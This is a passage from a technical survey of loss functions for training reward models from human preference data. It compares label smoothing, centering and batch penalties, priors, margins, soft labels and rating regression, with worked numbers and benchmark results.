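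Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argue that the worst damage comes from responses with few comparisons. They take three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The estimated gap between the first two scores is then close to its true value of 1, but the single vote sends the gap between the first and third to plus or minus infinity. The third response has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison, and a policy trained on the resulting scores would then learn to produce it, although it is worse than the first.

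Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which, with probability at least 9%, the fitted scores' expected loss on new votes exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In this problem, the third response has a 1 in n chance of appearing in each comparison. It appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of those single votes favor the response with the lower true score, so a single misleading vote occurs roughly 10% of the time. More data don't help, because the construction makes the third response rarer as n grows. They regard this as a model of real preference data, in which many kinds of response appear only a few times.

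Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, lets the model revise the labels. After each pass over the data, every label moves a fraction b of the way toward the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(d)

A small calculation shows how this treats common and rare pairs differently. Take a pair of free scores that appears in k of n comparisons, with a share p of the votes for A, and let η be the step size. In each round, the gap moves by 2η × (k/n) × (label − σ(d)), while the average label moves by b × (σ(d) − label). If both steps are small, the total rise in the gap is always K times the total fall in the label, where K = 2ηk/(bn). Both stop when the label equals the prediction, so the final gap satisfies

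d = K × (p − σ(d))

Suppose the settings give K = 100 for a pair with 1,000 votes, 73% of them for A. The score gap ends at 0.95, close to 0.99, the log-odds of a 73% preference. With the same settings, a pair with a single vote has K = 0.1, and its gap ends at 0.05. As Zhu and colleagues intend, the model learns a preference backed by many votes but learns very little from a single vote.

In a typical language-model dataset, however, every pair has one vote, so K is the same for all pairs. With free scores, all the gaps would then stop at the same point, as they do under label smoothing. Iterative smoothing can treat pairs differently only if the network's shared features link them. If a thousand similar pairs all favor the more accurate response, the network learns that pattern quickly and their labels hardly change. A label that contradicts the pattern moves toward the model's prediction.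 This helps if the label was a mistake, but it also erases correct labels for exceptions to the pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that their method outperformed the standard loss in simulations and with neural networks.

### Centering the scores

A different group of penalties acts on the level. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that adds the squared sum of a pair's two scores to the loss:

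loss = −log σ(s − t) + c × (s + t)²

TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, offers this penalty as an option for reward models, with a suggested coefficient c of 0.01. The penalty's slope is 2c(s + t) with respect to each score, so if the scores can be adjusted independently, it shifts both by the same amount without changing the gap between them.

With scores of 6.2 and 5.2 and c = 0.01, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the chosen score up by 0.27 and the rejected score down by 0.27, while the penalty pushes both down by 0.23. Together they raise the chosen score by 0.04 and lower the rejected one by 0.50. The average of the two scores keeps falling until it reaches zero, but the gap between them grows exactly as it would without the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever the scores average zero, even if they are +50 and −50.

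Centering therefore fixes the scores' origin but doesn't address the complaint about excess confidence. It can also remove useful information. If both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are poor, the penalty pulls both averages toward zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that score levels helped with filtering responses to different prompts, so a strong centering penalty might make a reward model worse at this. A small coefficient has a milder effect, particularly since the network must use the same weights for all prompts.

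### Growing representations and the batch penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the part of the network that makes the gaps grow. The gap w·z can be written as

d = ‖w‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ

where w and z are again the linear layer's weights and the difference between the two representations, and θ is the angle between them. The gap can grow if the layer's weights get larger, if the representations move apart, or if their difference lines up better with the weights.

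They found that ‖w‖ hardly changes during training. It starts at about 1 under the standard random initialization and was still near 1 after training for every model they tried, averaged over four runs. The distance between representations grew steadily, and by much more for some pairs than for others. They attribute the layer's stability to its small gradients, which are small at first because the two representations start close together, and later because the training signal weakens once they have separated.

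Small step sizes may explain it just as well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model for about 1,250 steps at a peak learning rate of two millionths. Under an optimizer like Adam, such a run can move each weight by roughly 0.001 in total, while a typical starting weight in a layer of that size is about 0.016, so the layer couldn't have grown much whatever its gradients were. But the backbone has billions of weights, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the representations.

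Hong and colleagues suggest that the uneven growth of representations causes overfitting, which they call over-optimization. To counter it they propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). For a batch of B pairs with 2B scores, the loss becomes

Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average of all 2B scores)²

This is looser than the penalty on each pair's sum, because one prompt may have an average score of +3 and another −3 as long as the whole batch averages zero.

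To test it, they trained reward models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences. Four test sets separated two kinds of novelty:

| Test set | Prompts | Language models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | seen in training | the 17 used in training |
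| Prompt-disjoint | new | the 17 used in training |
| Response-disjoint | seen in training | four new ones |
| Mutual-disjoint | new | four new ones |

Performance dropped more with new response models than with new prompts. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For one model trained with the plain loss, it was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. Models trained with BSR agreed most closely with ArmoRM on all four test sets, and their advantage over models trained with the plain loss grew with model size.

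The same experiment tested three other losses that help assess this explanation. Adding separate pointwise terms for the two responses, which should inflate the scores further, lowered accuracy, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. A hinge loss, max(0, m − d), has zero gradient once the gap d reaches a chosen value m, and it sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from new models. But dividing the gap by √(s² + t²), which removes any reward for making the scores larger, did worse than the plain loss everywhere. It should have helped if large representations were simply harmful. Hong and colleagues conclude that the size of a representation carries some useful information and should be gently restrained rather than removed.

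### Why does a sum of zero help?

Large positive and negative scores can also average zero, so it isn't obvious why BSR would restrain scores. Hong and colleagues explain its effect with a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would pull in outliers on both sides. That gradient comes from a penalty on the squares of individual scores. The formula above gives every response the same gradient, the batch average divided by the number of pairs. If scores can change independently, the penalty only shifts the whole batch up or down.

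When responses share weights, the penalty can also change which features produce the gap between scores. Consider again the pair whose chosen response has the features (1, 0) and whose rejected response has (2, 1), for length and factual errors. The plain loss moves both weights by equal amounts in the negative direction, so the model penalizes length as much as errors. Now suppose the two scores must sum to zero. The weights must then have the proportions 1 to −3, so the model rewards length a third as strongly as it penalizes errors. The chosen response scores a and the rejected one −a, for any positive a, so the gap of 2a is still unlimited.

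Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, fit this account. The worse response has the more elaborate style in its hard pairs, and the better response does in its easy pairs. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs released with *Skywork-Reward*. For the plain loss, they used the model that Liu and colleagues published. The figures are accuracies in percent.

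| Penalty weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The improvement of more than 5% that Hong and colleagues report is in accuracy on hard pairs. Accuracy on easy pairs fell by almost as much, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A model that relied less on style would show this pattern. Another team had trained the baseline, so differences in training could have contributed, but this is unlikely because the run with the smallest penalty nearly matched the baseline. The trade may still be worthwhile, since Hong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the quality of policies trained on a reward model, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlates with it.

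They also measured effective rank, a statistic for how many directions the representations spread over. For the plain model it rose from 23.3 on training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, while with BSR it barely changed, from 33.5 to 33.6. The plain loss had apparently squeezed the representations of training responses into fewer directions than those of new responses. This supports the claim that BSR changes the representations, but it doesn't show that smaller gaps are the cause.

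Hong and colleagues trained their policies with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. They first trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a plain reward model. As measured by ArmoRM, the policy improved and then stalled in the second half of training, but with a BSR reward model it kept improving. They then trained a similar policy with the larger reward models, using λ = 0.001, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0 using length-adjusted win rates.

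| Policy | Average response length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The responses became 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning, and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the plain reward model. The 7% gain in win rate is relative to the plain reward model's 8.41% and amounts to 0.61 percentage points, or about five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. That gain could easily be chance, but the change in length is much too large to be.

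RLOO's subtraction cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so the BSR policy can't have benefited from a better overall score level. The reward model must have either ranked responses differently or put different gaps between their scores. The policy's shorter outputs suggest that the ranking changed, with the reward model giving less credit for length.

### Priors on the scores

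Statisticians have a more direct way to prevent infinite estimates. Before seeing any votes, they assume that extreme scores are improbable. With a Gaussian prior of variance v centered on zero, the most probable scores minimize

sum over votes of −log σ(gap) + sum over responses of (score²) / (2v)

As Fageot and colleagues proved, these scores are always finite. For a single pair with k votes, of which a share p favor A, the two scores end up equally far from zero on opposite sides, and the gap satisfies

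d = 2kv × (p − σ(d))

This has the same form as the result for iterative smoothing, with 2kv in place of K. The prior dominates when votes are few and loses influence as they accumulate. The table compares the final gaps for a free pair under the remedies.

| Method | One vote, for A | Ten votes, all for A | 100 votes, 75 for A | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | no limit | no limit | 1.10 | free |
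| IPO, in DPO's units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | free |
| 10% label smoothing | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.85 | free |
| Centering penalty | no limit | no limit | 1.10 | zero |
| Gaussian prior, v = 1 | 0.67 | 2.13 | 1.07 | zero |

Of these, only the Gaussian prior gives a larger gap for ten unanimous votes than for one. It also barely changes the gap for the 100 divided votes. This advantage disappears in a dataset with one vote per pair, where a prior on free scores gives every pair the same gap of 0.67 and the choice of v matters as much as the choice of ε does in label smoothing.

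Neural networks are rarely trained with a prior on their scores. The closest common practice is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and corresponds loosely to a Gaussian prior on the weights. It can be far too weak to matter: with the learning rate and weight decay that Liu and colleagues used for their eight-billion-parameter model, it shrinks the weights by about one part in a million over an entire training run.

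Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the prior on the win probability instead. Their network reads the two responses together with N example comparisons, which show it whose preferences to follow. For each response it produces a utility and a confidence score. The difference in utilities, passed through the sigmoid, gives a mean win probability μ, and the confidence scores give a concentration c, which is higher when the model is surer of μ. Together these define a Beta distribution over the win probability z, with parameters μc and (1 − μ)c. The loss on a pair is

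−(average of log z) + λ(N) × KL divergence of this Beta distribution from the prior

The prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The penalty weight λ(N) is a constant λ divided by N, so the model may become more confident as it sees more examples.

Their theorem gives the exact minimum. With the uniform prior,

μ = (1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N)) and c = 2 + 1/λ(N)

If λ(N) = 1, the best win probability is 2/3, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior also gives 2/3 after one success in one trial. In general, the gap is log(1 + 1/λ(N)). With λ = 1 and eight examples, the gap is log 9 ≈ 2.20, the same as under 10% label smoothing.

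Label smoothing and the Bayesian loss can have the same target for the score gap, but they differ in how strongly they correct a gap that overshoots it. Under label smoothing, the gradient pulling the gap back never exceeds ε, however large the gap becomes. Under the Bayesian loss with a fixed concentration, the gradient grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ), which is roughly exponential in the gap. A model trained with the Bayesian loss would therefore rarely have gaps far above the target.

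The theorem establishes less than the guarantee against over-optimization that Hong, Tang and Wang claim for it. The minimum applies to one pair whose outputs the model can set freely, and it is the same for every pair with the same N, regardless of what people think of the two responses. A finite gap on training pairs also doesn't guarantee that a policy's true quality keeps rising along with its score. And because the loss depends on the difference in utilities, it doesn't constrain their average level. In their experiments, more examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%, which shows that the model can learn from examples but not whether limiting the gap improved its scores.

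### Comparisons that favor the plain loss

Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss to find one that better separated chosen and rejected responses. They trained Gemma-2-27B on their 80,000 pairs with each one and tested each resulting model on RewardBench. Accuracies are again in percent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
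| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

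Liu and colleagues describe all seven as ways to widen the gap, but two of them also limit it. The hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches m. Margin mean squared error, (d − m)², has the same form as IPO's loss and pulls larger gaps back to m. Both scored below the plain loss on average. The focal losses give less weight to pairs the model already orders confidently, which slows the growth of wide gaps without stopping it. They scored close to the plain loss.

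Differences of a few tenths of a point in this table are not evidence that one loss is better than another. Dividing the gap by a temperature changes the units of the scores but not the preferences they can express, yet it moved the average by 0.1 points and Chat by 1.5. Only the pointwise loss, margin mean squared error and perhaps the tempered log are clearly behind. The maintainers of RewardBench found that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with prompts in the benchmark. Removing them raised the plain model's average to 94.3, so the overlap hadn't inflated its score, but Liu and colleagues didn't publish results for the other losses on the cleaned data.

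The table is still evidence against the claim that restraint improves ranking. The plain model trained for two passes over hard labels, and this repetition should have encouraged overconfidence, but the model led the RewardBench leaderboard when Liu and colleagues published their results. They didn't compare it with label smoothing or centering, but in Xie and colleagues' experiment, smoothing lowered Reasoning accuracy by about three points.

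All these figures measure accuracy, so a loss with a stopping point could produce much better probabilities and still score lower on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether very high scores on the benchmark reflect better rewards for reinforcement learning or overfitting. RewardBench also resembles the plain loss's training data more closely than do Hong and colleagues' tests with new response models, where the hinge loss sometimes did better.

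The results for margin mean squared error show that a stopping point can hurt performance. This objective gave the second-best Safety score and the best Reasoning score in the table, but it lost 5.6 points on Chat. Its target gap is the same for a harmless difference in tone as for a wrong answer, so the model may have to exaggerate minor features of chat responses to reach it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A target that varied from pair to pair would avoid the problem, but a hard label doesn't contain the information needed to set one.

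## The view that comparisons leave out how much better one response is

Suppose an annotator rates responses from 1 to 10. She gives one pair of responses 9 and 8, and another pair 9 and 2. If the dataset keeps only hard labels, the two pairs look the same, because each has one winner. The plain Bradley-Terry loss will widen both score gaps without limit, and label smoothing or IPO will stop both at the same value. Some researchers conclude that limiting the gaps can't recover the difference between the pairs, so developers have to find out how strong each preference is and train on that too.

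Collecting more votes per pair would only partly make up for the missing information, because the share of people who prefer a response is not the same as how strongly they prefer it. A response that everyone finds slightly better wins every vote, just as it would if everyone found it far better.

### Where the strength enters the loss

Meta added strength to the loss as a margin when it trained reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, describe how it worked. Annotators' ratings translated into a four-point scale, each point on the scale had a fixed margin m, and the loss subtracted that margin from the gap d:

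loss = −log σ(d − m)

push = σ(m − d)

The push is still one half when the gap reaches m, whereas under the plain loss it falls to one half at a gap of zero. With a larger m, the gap must therefore be wider before the push falls to the same level.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the log-sigmoid, where it acts as a weight. They call this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

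loss = −m × log σ(d)

push = m × σ(−d)

It has the same effect as putting m copies of the pair into the dataset.

Kim and colleagues' own method, margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), turns the strength into a soft label. A constant γ sets how quickly a difference in ratings becomes a confident preference:

label = σ(γ × rating difference)

push = σ(γ × rating difference) − σ(d)

The push reaches zero when the gap equals γ times the rating difference.

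Suppose the annotator in the example also calls 9 against 8 "slightly better" and 9 against 2 "much better". Wang and colleagues set m to 1 for the first verdict and 3 for the second. For the soft label, the rating differences are 1 and 7, and Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for reward models. The last column of the table gives the gap between free scores at τ = 76, when the gap for an ordinary hard label has reached 5.

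| Method | Ratings | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 3 | Gap at τ = 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 9 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Plain loss | 9 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Margin inside | 9 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| Margin inside | 9 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| Weight outside | 9 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Weight outside | 9 and 2 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| Soft label | 9 and 8 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
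| Soft label | 9 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 3.5 |

Only the soft label gives a loss that is lowest at a finite gap. With margins, both gaps keep growing but stay about 2 apart, which is the difference between the margins. A weight of 3, like NormBT's weights, acts like longer training and eventually adds only log 3, or 1.1, to the gap. All of these losses depend only on the gap, so, like the plain loss, they don't determine the overall level of the scores.

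With margins or weights, score gaps also stop corresponding to vote shares. If 75% of annotators prefer response A, and every vote on either side has a margin of 1, the model learns a gap of 1.78 instead of 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to 86%. Weights can even change which response scores higher. In the earlier dataset where the longer response won 60 of 100 pairs, suppose it was slightly better in those 60 and the shorter response was much better in the other 40. The weights add up to 60 for the longer response and 120 for the shorter one, so the model learns to score shorter responses higher. A developer might well want this, but the score no longer predicts which response most annotators would pick.

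### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

Ratings also allow a developer to do without comparisons. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating of a single response by minimizing (score − rating)². Each score stops at its own rating, which fixes the level and scale of the scores as well as their order. (Ordinal reward models use ratings too, but predict a probability for each point on the rating scale.)

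Wang and colleagues wanted to compare the two approaches fairly. Existing datasets contained either ratings or comparisons, so any difference between models trained on them could have come from the prompts and responses. The researchers therefore had three to five annotators rate both responses in each pair for helpfulness and four other qualities, then say which was better and by how much. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training on comparisons. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The figures are percent accuracy on RewardBench.

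| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin inside | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weight outside | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Weight outside, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

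Using preference strength as a weight raised the average by 1.2 points, while using it as a margin left the average unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave.

These differences are small given how they were measured. For each method, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest RewardBench average. Selecting the best checkpoint favors methods whose results vary a lot between checkpoints. The weighted loss also scored 1.9 points lower than the plain loss on Reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO versions of the three pairwise losses, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

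The reason a weight might work better than a margin is also uncertain. Training follows the slope of the loss, and when a response is much better and the gap is 1, the two slopes are nearly equal, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the weighted loss. Wang and colleagues instead compare the sizes of the losses, which are 2.13 and 0.94, and argue that the margin loss heavily penalizes the model for a pair it has ordered correctly. The slopes differ more at other gaps. At −3, where the model has made a serious mistake, the weighted loss is nearly three times as steep as the margin loss. At +3, where the order is already right, the margin loss is more than three times as steep. The weighted loss thus concentrates training on mistakes about clear preferences, which is probably what helps accuracy.

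The best result came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. To test whether the comparisons added information, Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with pairs they constructed from the ratings. The average was 92.9, no better than the regression model's 93.0. Ratings on a five-point scale are coarse, and annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

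The experiment also gives some idea of how far pairwise training can move scores. The regression model predicted ratings between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues trained it further with the weighted loss and then extrapolated the change in its weights by a factor of about 1.5, which raised its RewardBench average to 94.1. The final model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be a chosen response as a rejected one. The extrapolation must have contributed to the spread, so pairwise training alone may have moved the scores less.

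### Soft labels from ratings

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10. They trained reward models from the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. RewardBench accuracies are in percent, and "Prior Sets" is an additional category of older preference datasets.

| Model | Labels | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
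|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | hard | 63.6 | 94.4 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| 2B | MMPO | 65.7 | 96.1 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| 7B | hard | 73.3 | 96.9 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| 7B | MMPO | 74.6 | 96.1 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

The averages rose by 2.1 and 1.3 points. Reasoning accuracy rose by 4.5 points in the smaller model but fell by 6.1 in the larger one.

In a best-of-n test, each reward model picked responses to the questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the MMPO models' picks scored 5.28 and 7.45, against 5.16 and 7.40 for the ordinary models. With 16 candidates, the ordinary models did slightly better. Kim and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the MMPO models resist over-optimization, since having more candidates gives a reward model more chances to pick a response it wrongly scores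 highly. The differences are very small, though, and the scores for the larger ordinary model's picks leveled off instead of falling.

Kim and colleagues' most useful control compares the DPO version of MMPO with label smoothing, because MMPO might help merely by keeping gaps finite, which smoothing also does. On MT-Bench, the seven-billion-parameter policy scored 7.53 with MMPO, 7.40 with plain DPO, and 7.12 with smoothing of either 10% or 20%. This suggests that varying the target from pair to pair matters more than softening it. However, they chose their checkpoints by MT-Bench score, which makes MMPO's 0.13-point lead over plain DPO hard to trust.

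The calibration result also comes from policies, and Kim and colleagues didn't report the ECE of their reward models. On Prior Sets, the implicit scores of the seven-billion-parameter DPO policy had an ECE of 0.198, and those of the MMPO policy had an ECE of 0.097. Accuracy on the same data rose from 58.3% to 67.7%. Better accuracy reduces an overconfident model's ECE even when its score gaps are no narrower, so some of the improvement may have come from ordering responses more accurately.

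The soft labels may also not be true preference rates. Kim and colleagues tuned γ for accuracy on validation data, and the chosen value differed between models trained on the same ratings: 2.2 for the smaller DPO policy, 1.1 for the larger one, and 0.5 for the reward models. A one-point advantage in GPT-4's rating therefore becomes a win probability of 90%, 75% or 62%. People's preferences don't depend on which model is being trained, so at most one of these values can be right. A developer who wanted calibrated gaps would have to fit γ to repeated votes on the same pairs.

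### Training only on clear preferences

A developer without ratings can try to estimate the strength of each preference from how similar the two responses are. Kim and colleagues found that more similar responses tend to have closer ratings, but with a lot of scatter. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used the gap between the scores that a reward model gave the two responses. They trained this model on hard labels, kept the pairs from its training data with the widest gaps, and trained a second reward model on them.

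Lin and colleagues justify this by comparing the loss on a hard label with the loss on the true preference rate p. On a pair with gap d, the two losses differ by (1 − p) × d. They then average the square of this difference over the dataset, but they average (1 − p)² and d² separately, as if the preference rate and the gap were unrelated. The same conclusion, that hard labels do the least harm on clear preferences, follows more simply from the push. A hard label puts 1 in place of p, which adds an error of 1 − p to the push. This error is 0.5 for an even split and 0.03 if 97% of people agree.

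The method depends on the first model's gaps reflecting the strength of preferences. To check this, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40%. Among the fifth with the widest gaps, it did so for more than half, and it agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time. This counts against the strongest form of the view that hard labels can't convey strength. A network trained on many similar pairs can recover part of the strength of a preference from how often their labels agree, even though no single label contains it.

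Lin and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used those models to train policies. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows each policy's win rate and, in parentheses, the share of training pairs that were kept.

| Base model | All pairs | Random pairs | Pairs with the widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
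| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

These are the best results among several subset sizes. For Mistral, discarding 40% of the pairs at random raised the win rate by 4.5 points, which suggests that differences of that size can arise by chance. Selecting pairs by gap beat training on the full data by 5 to 11 points and beat random selection at nearly every subset size.

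Lin and colleagues also report higher "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response. This isn't calibration in the usual sense, because overconfidence can raise it. Actual accuracy was similar for all their reward models, so filtering had made the second models more confident but no more accurate.

Kim and colleagues found that discarding weak preferences doesn't always help. They ran DPO after removing pairs with small differences in rating. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.40 to between 6.93 and 7.07. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which ranks Reddit comments by users' votes, it raised the score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08. MMPO, which kept all the pairs, did better than filtering on both datasets. Near-ties seem to help when their labels are reliable, and to hurt when the labels are mostly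 noise and the loss treats them as certain.

### Ratings are noisy too

The main reply to this view is that people are worse at judging how much better a response is than at judging which is better. Lin and colleagues mention the instability of human scores as a reason preference datasets use comparisons.

Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between their annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.49 for the direction and strength of preferences together. They then kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed widely, and removed another 22% on which the verdicts averaged to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88, partly because the procedure selects verdicts that agree.

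The cleaning mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with wide disagreement, the average accuracy of their best unextrapolated model fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using all the verdicts instead of the three most similar lowered it further to 92.3%. But the cleaning also removes the pairs people disagree on most, so the model isn't trained on pairs whose scores should be nearly equal. It may therefore score such pairs too far apart, even if its ranking is accurate.

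Strength also has to be measured in comparable units. In the Reddit data, a pair of comments with 142 and 140 net votes gets the same soft label as a pair with 4 and 2, although the second difference is proportionally much larger. The vote differences in the full dataset run from 1 to about 43,000. Kim and colleagues drew a quarter of their sample from pairs that differ by 27 votes or more. Those pairs have soft labels above 99.9% with the γ of 0.3 used for the larger policy, which makes them almost the same as hard labels.

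Raters may also be more generous on some prompts than on others. A rater might give two essays 9 and 8, but give two poems that are just as good as the essays 4 and 3. A model trained by regression on these ratings has to fit the five-point difference between the prompts, while a loss based on differences within a prompt uses only the one-point advantage in each pair.

### Regressing ratings or their differences

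Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze when it pays to use differences. They assume that a numerical reward has three parts:

reward = f(x, y) + b(x) + noise

The model has to learn f, which depends on the response y. The offset b depends only on the prompt x and can take any form. Value regression (VR) minimizes the squared error between scores and rewards. Value difference regression (VDR) takes every pair of responses to the same prompt and minimizes the squared error between the difference in their scores and the difference in their rewards, so the offset cancels. The analysis doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves open whether the same trade-offs apply to it.

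When the learned function comes from a finite set, Lee and colleagues' error bound for VR includes a term for how badly the best function in the set fits the rewards and their offsets. More data doesn't reduce this term, and the bound for VDR doesn't contain it. They also construct a case where VR keeps choosing worse responses no matter how many prompts it learns from, while VDR almost always chooses the best ones.

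For linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of features, neither method always wins. Let N be the number of rated responses, v the variance of the noise, and d the number of features. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bounds on the squared error in comparing responses are

VR: ε + v × d / N

VDR: v × d′ / N

Here ε is the error of the best linear fit, including error caused by the offsets, and d′ counts only the independent directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is never larger than d. These terms appear to favor VDR, but a sharper analysis of VR without offsets removes that advantage. The smaller terms can favor either method, depending on how evenly the informative responses or pairs are distributed.

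An example adapted from Lee and colleagues shows how differencing can lose information. Suppose each response has one feature, equal to 1 in 99% of responses and 2 in the rest, and the reward is a constant θ times the feature, plus noise. VR can estimate θ from every response, because responses with a feature value of 1 have an average reward of θ. VDR can estimate θ only from pairs with different feature values, which make up about 2% of all pairs, and each difference contains the noise of two ratings. If the reward also includes an unknown offset, VR loses its advantage, because the average reward of responses with a feature value of 1 is then the sum of θ and the offset.

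A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt showed the same trade-off. Without offsets, VR chose better responses than VDR in every run where the behavior policy produced any informative pairs. When such pairs were rare, VR remained better with small offsets but became worse as the offsets grew.

Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on frozen representations from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the rewards for responses to 800 training prompts, and the scorers selected responses to 200 new prompts. Regret is the difference in reward between the best available response and the one selected. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, VDR had significantly lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, the advantage was inconsistent. Preference datasets often have only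 two responses per prompt. Wang and colleagues' data did, and regression and the weighted pairwise loss performed about equally well on it.

Regret here depends only on choices between responses to the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure any benefit from VR learning the level of the scores. A developer who filters responses across prompts might still prefer VR if the differences in level reflect quality rather than how generous the raters were.

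### Scoring steps of reasoning

Pairwise losses may also help when the original labels are absolute. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers usually train them pointwise, on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that pointwise training makes the models too lenient. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect. A pointwise model can reduce its loss by giving most steps a high score.

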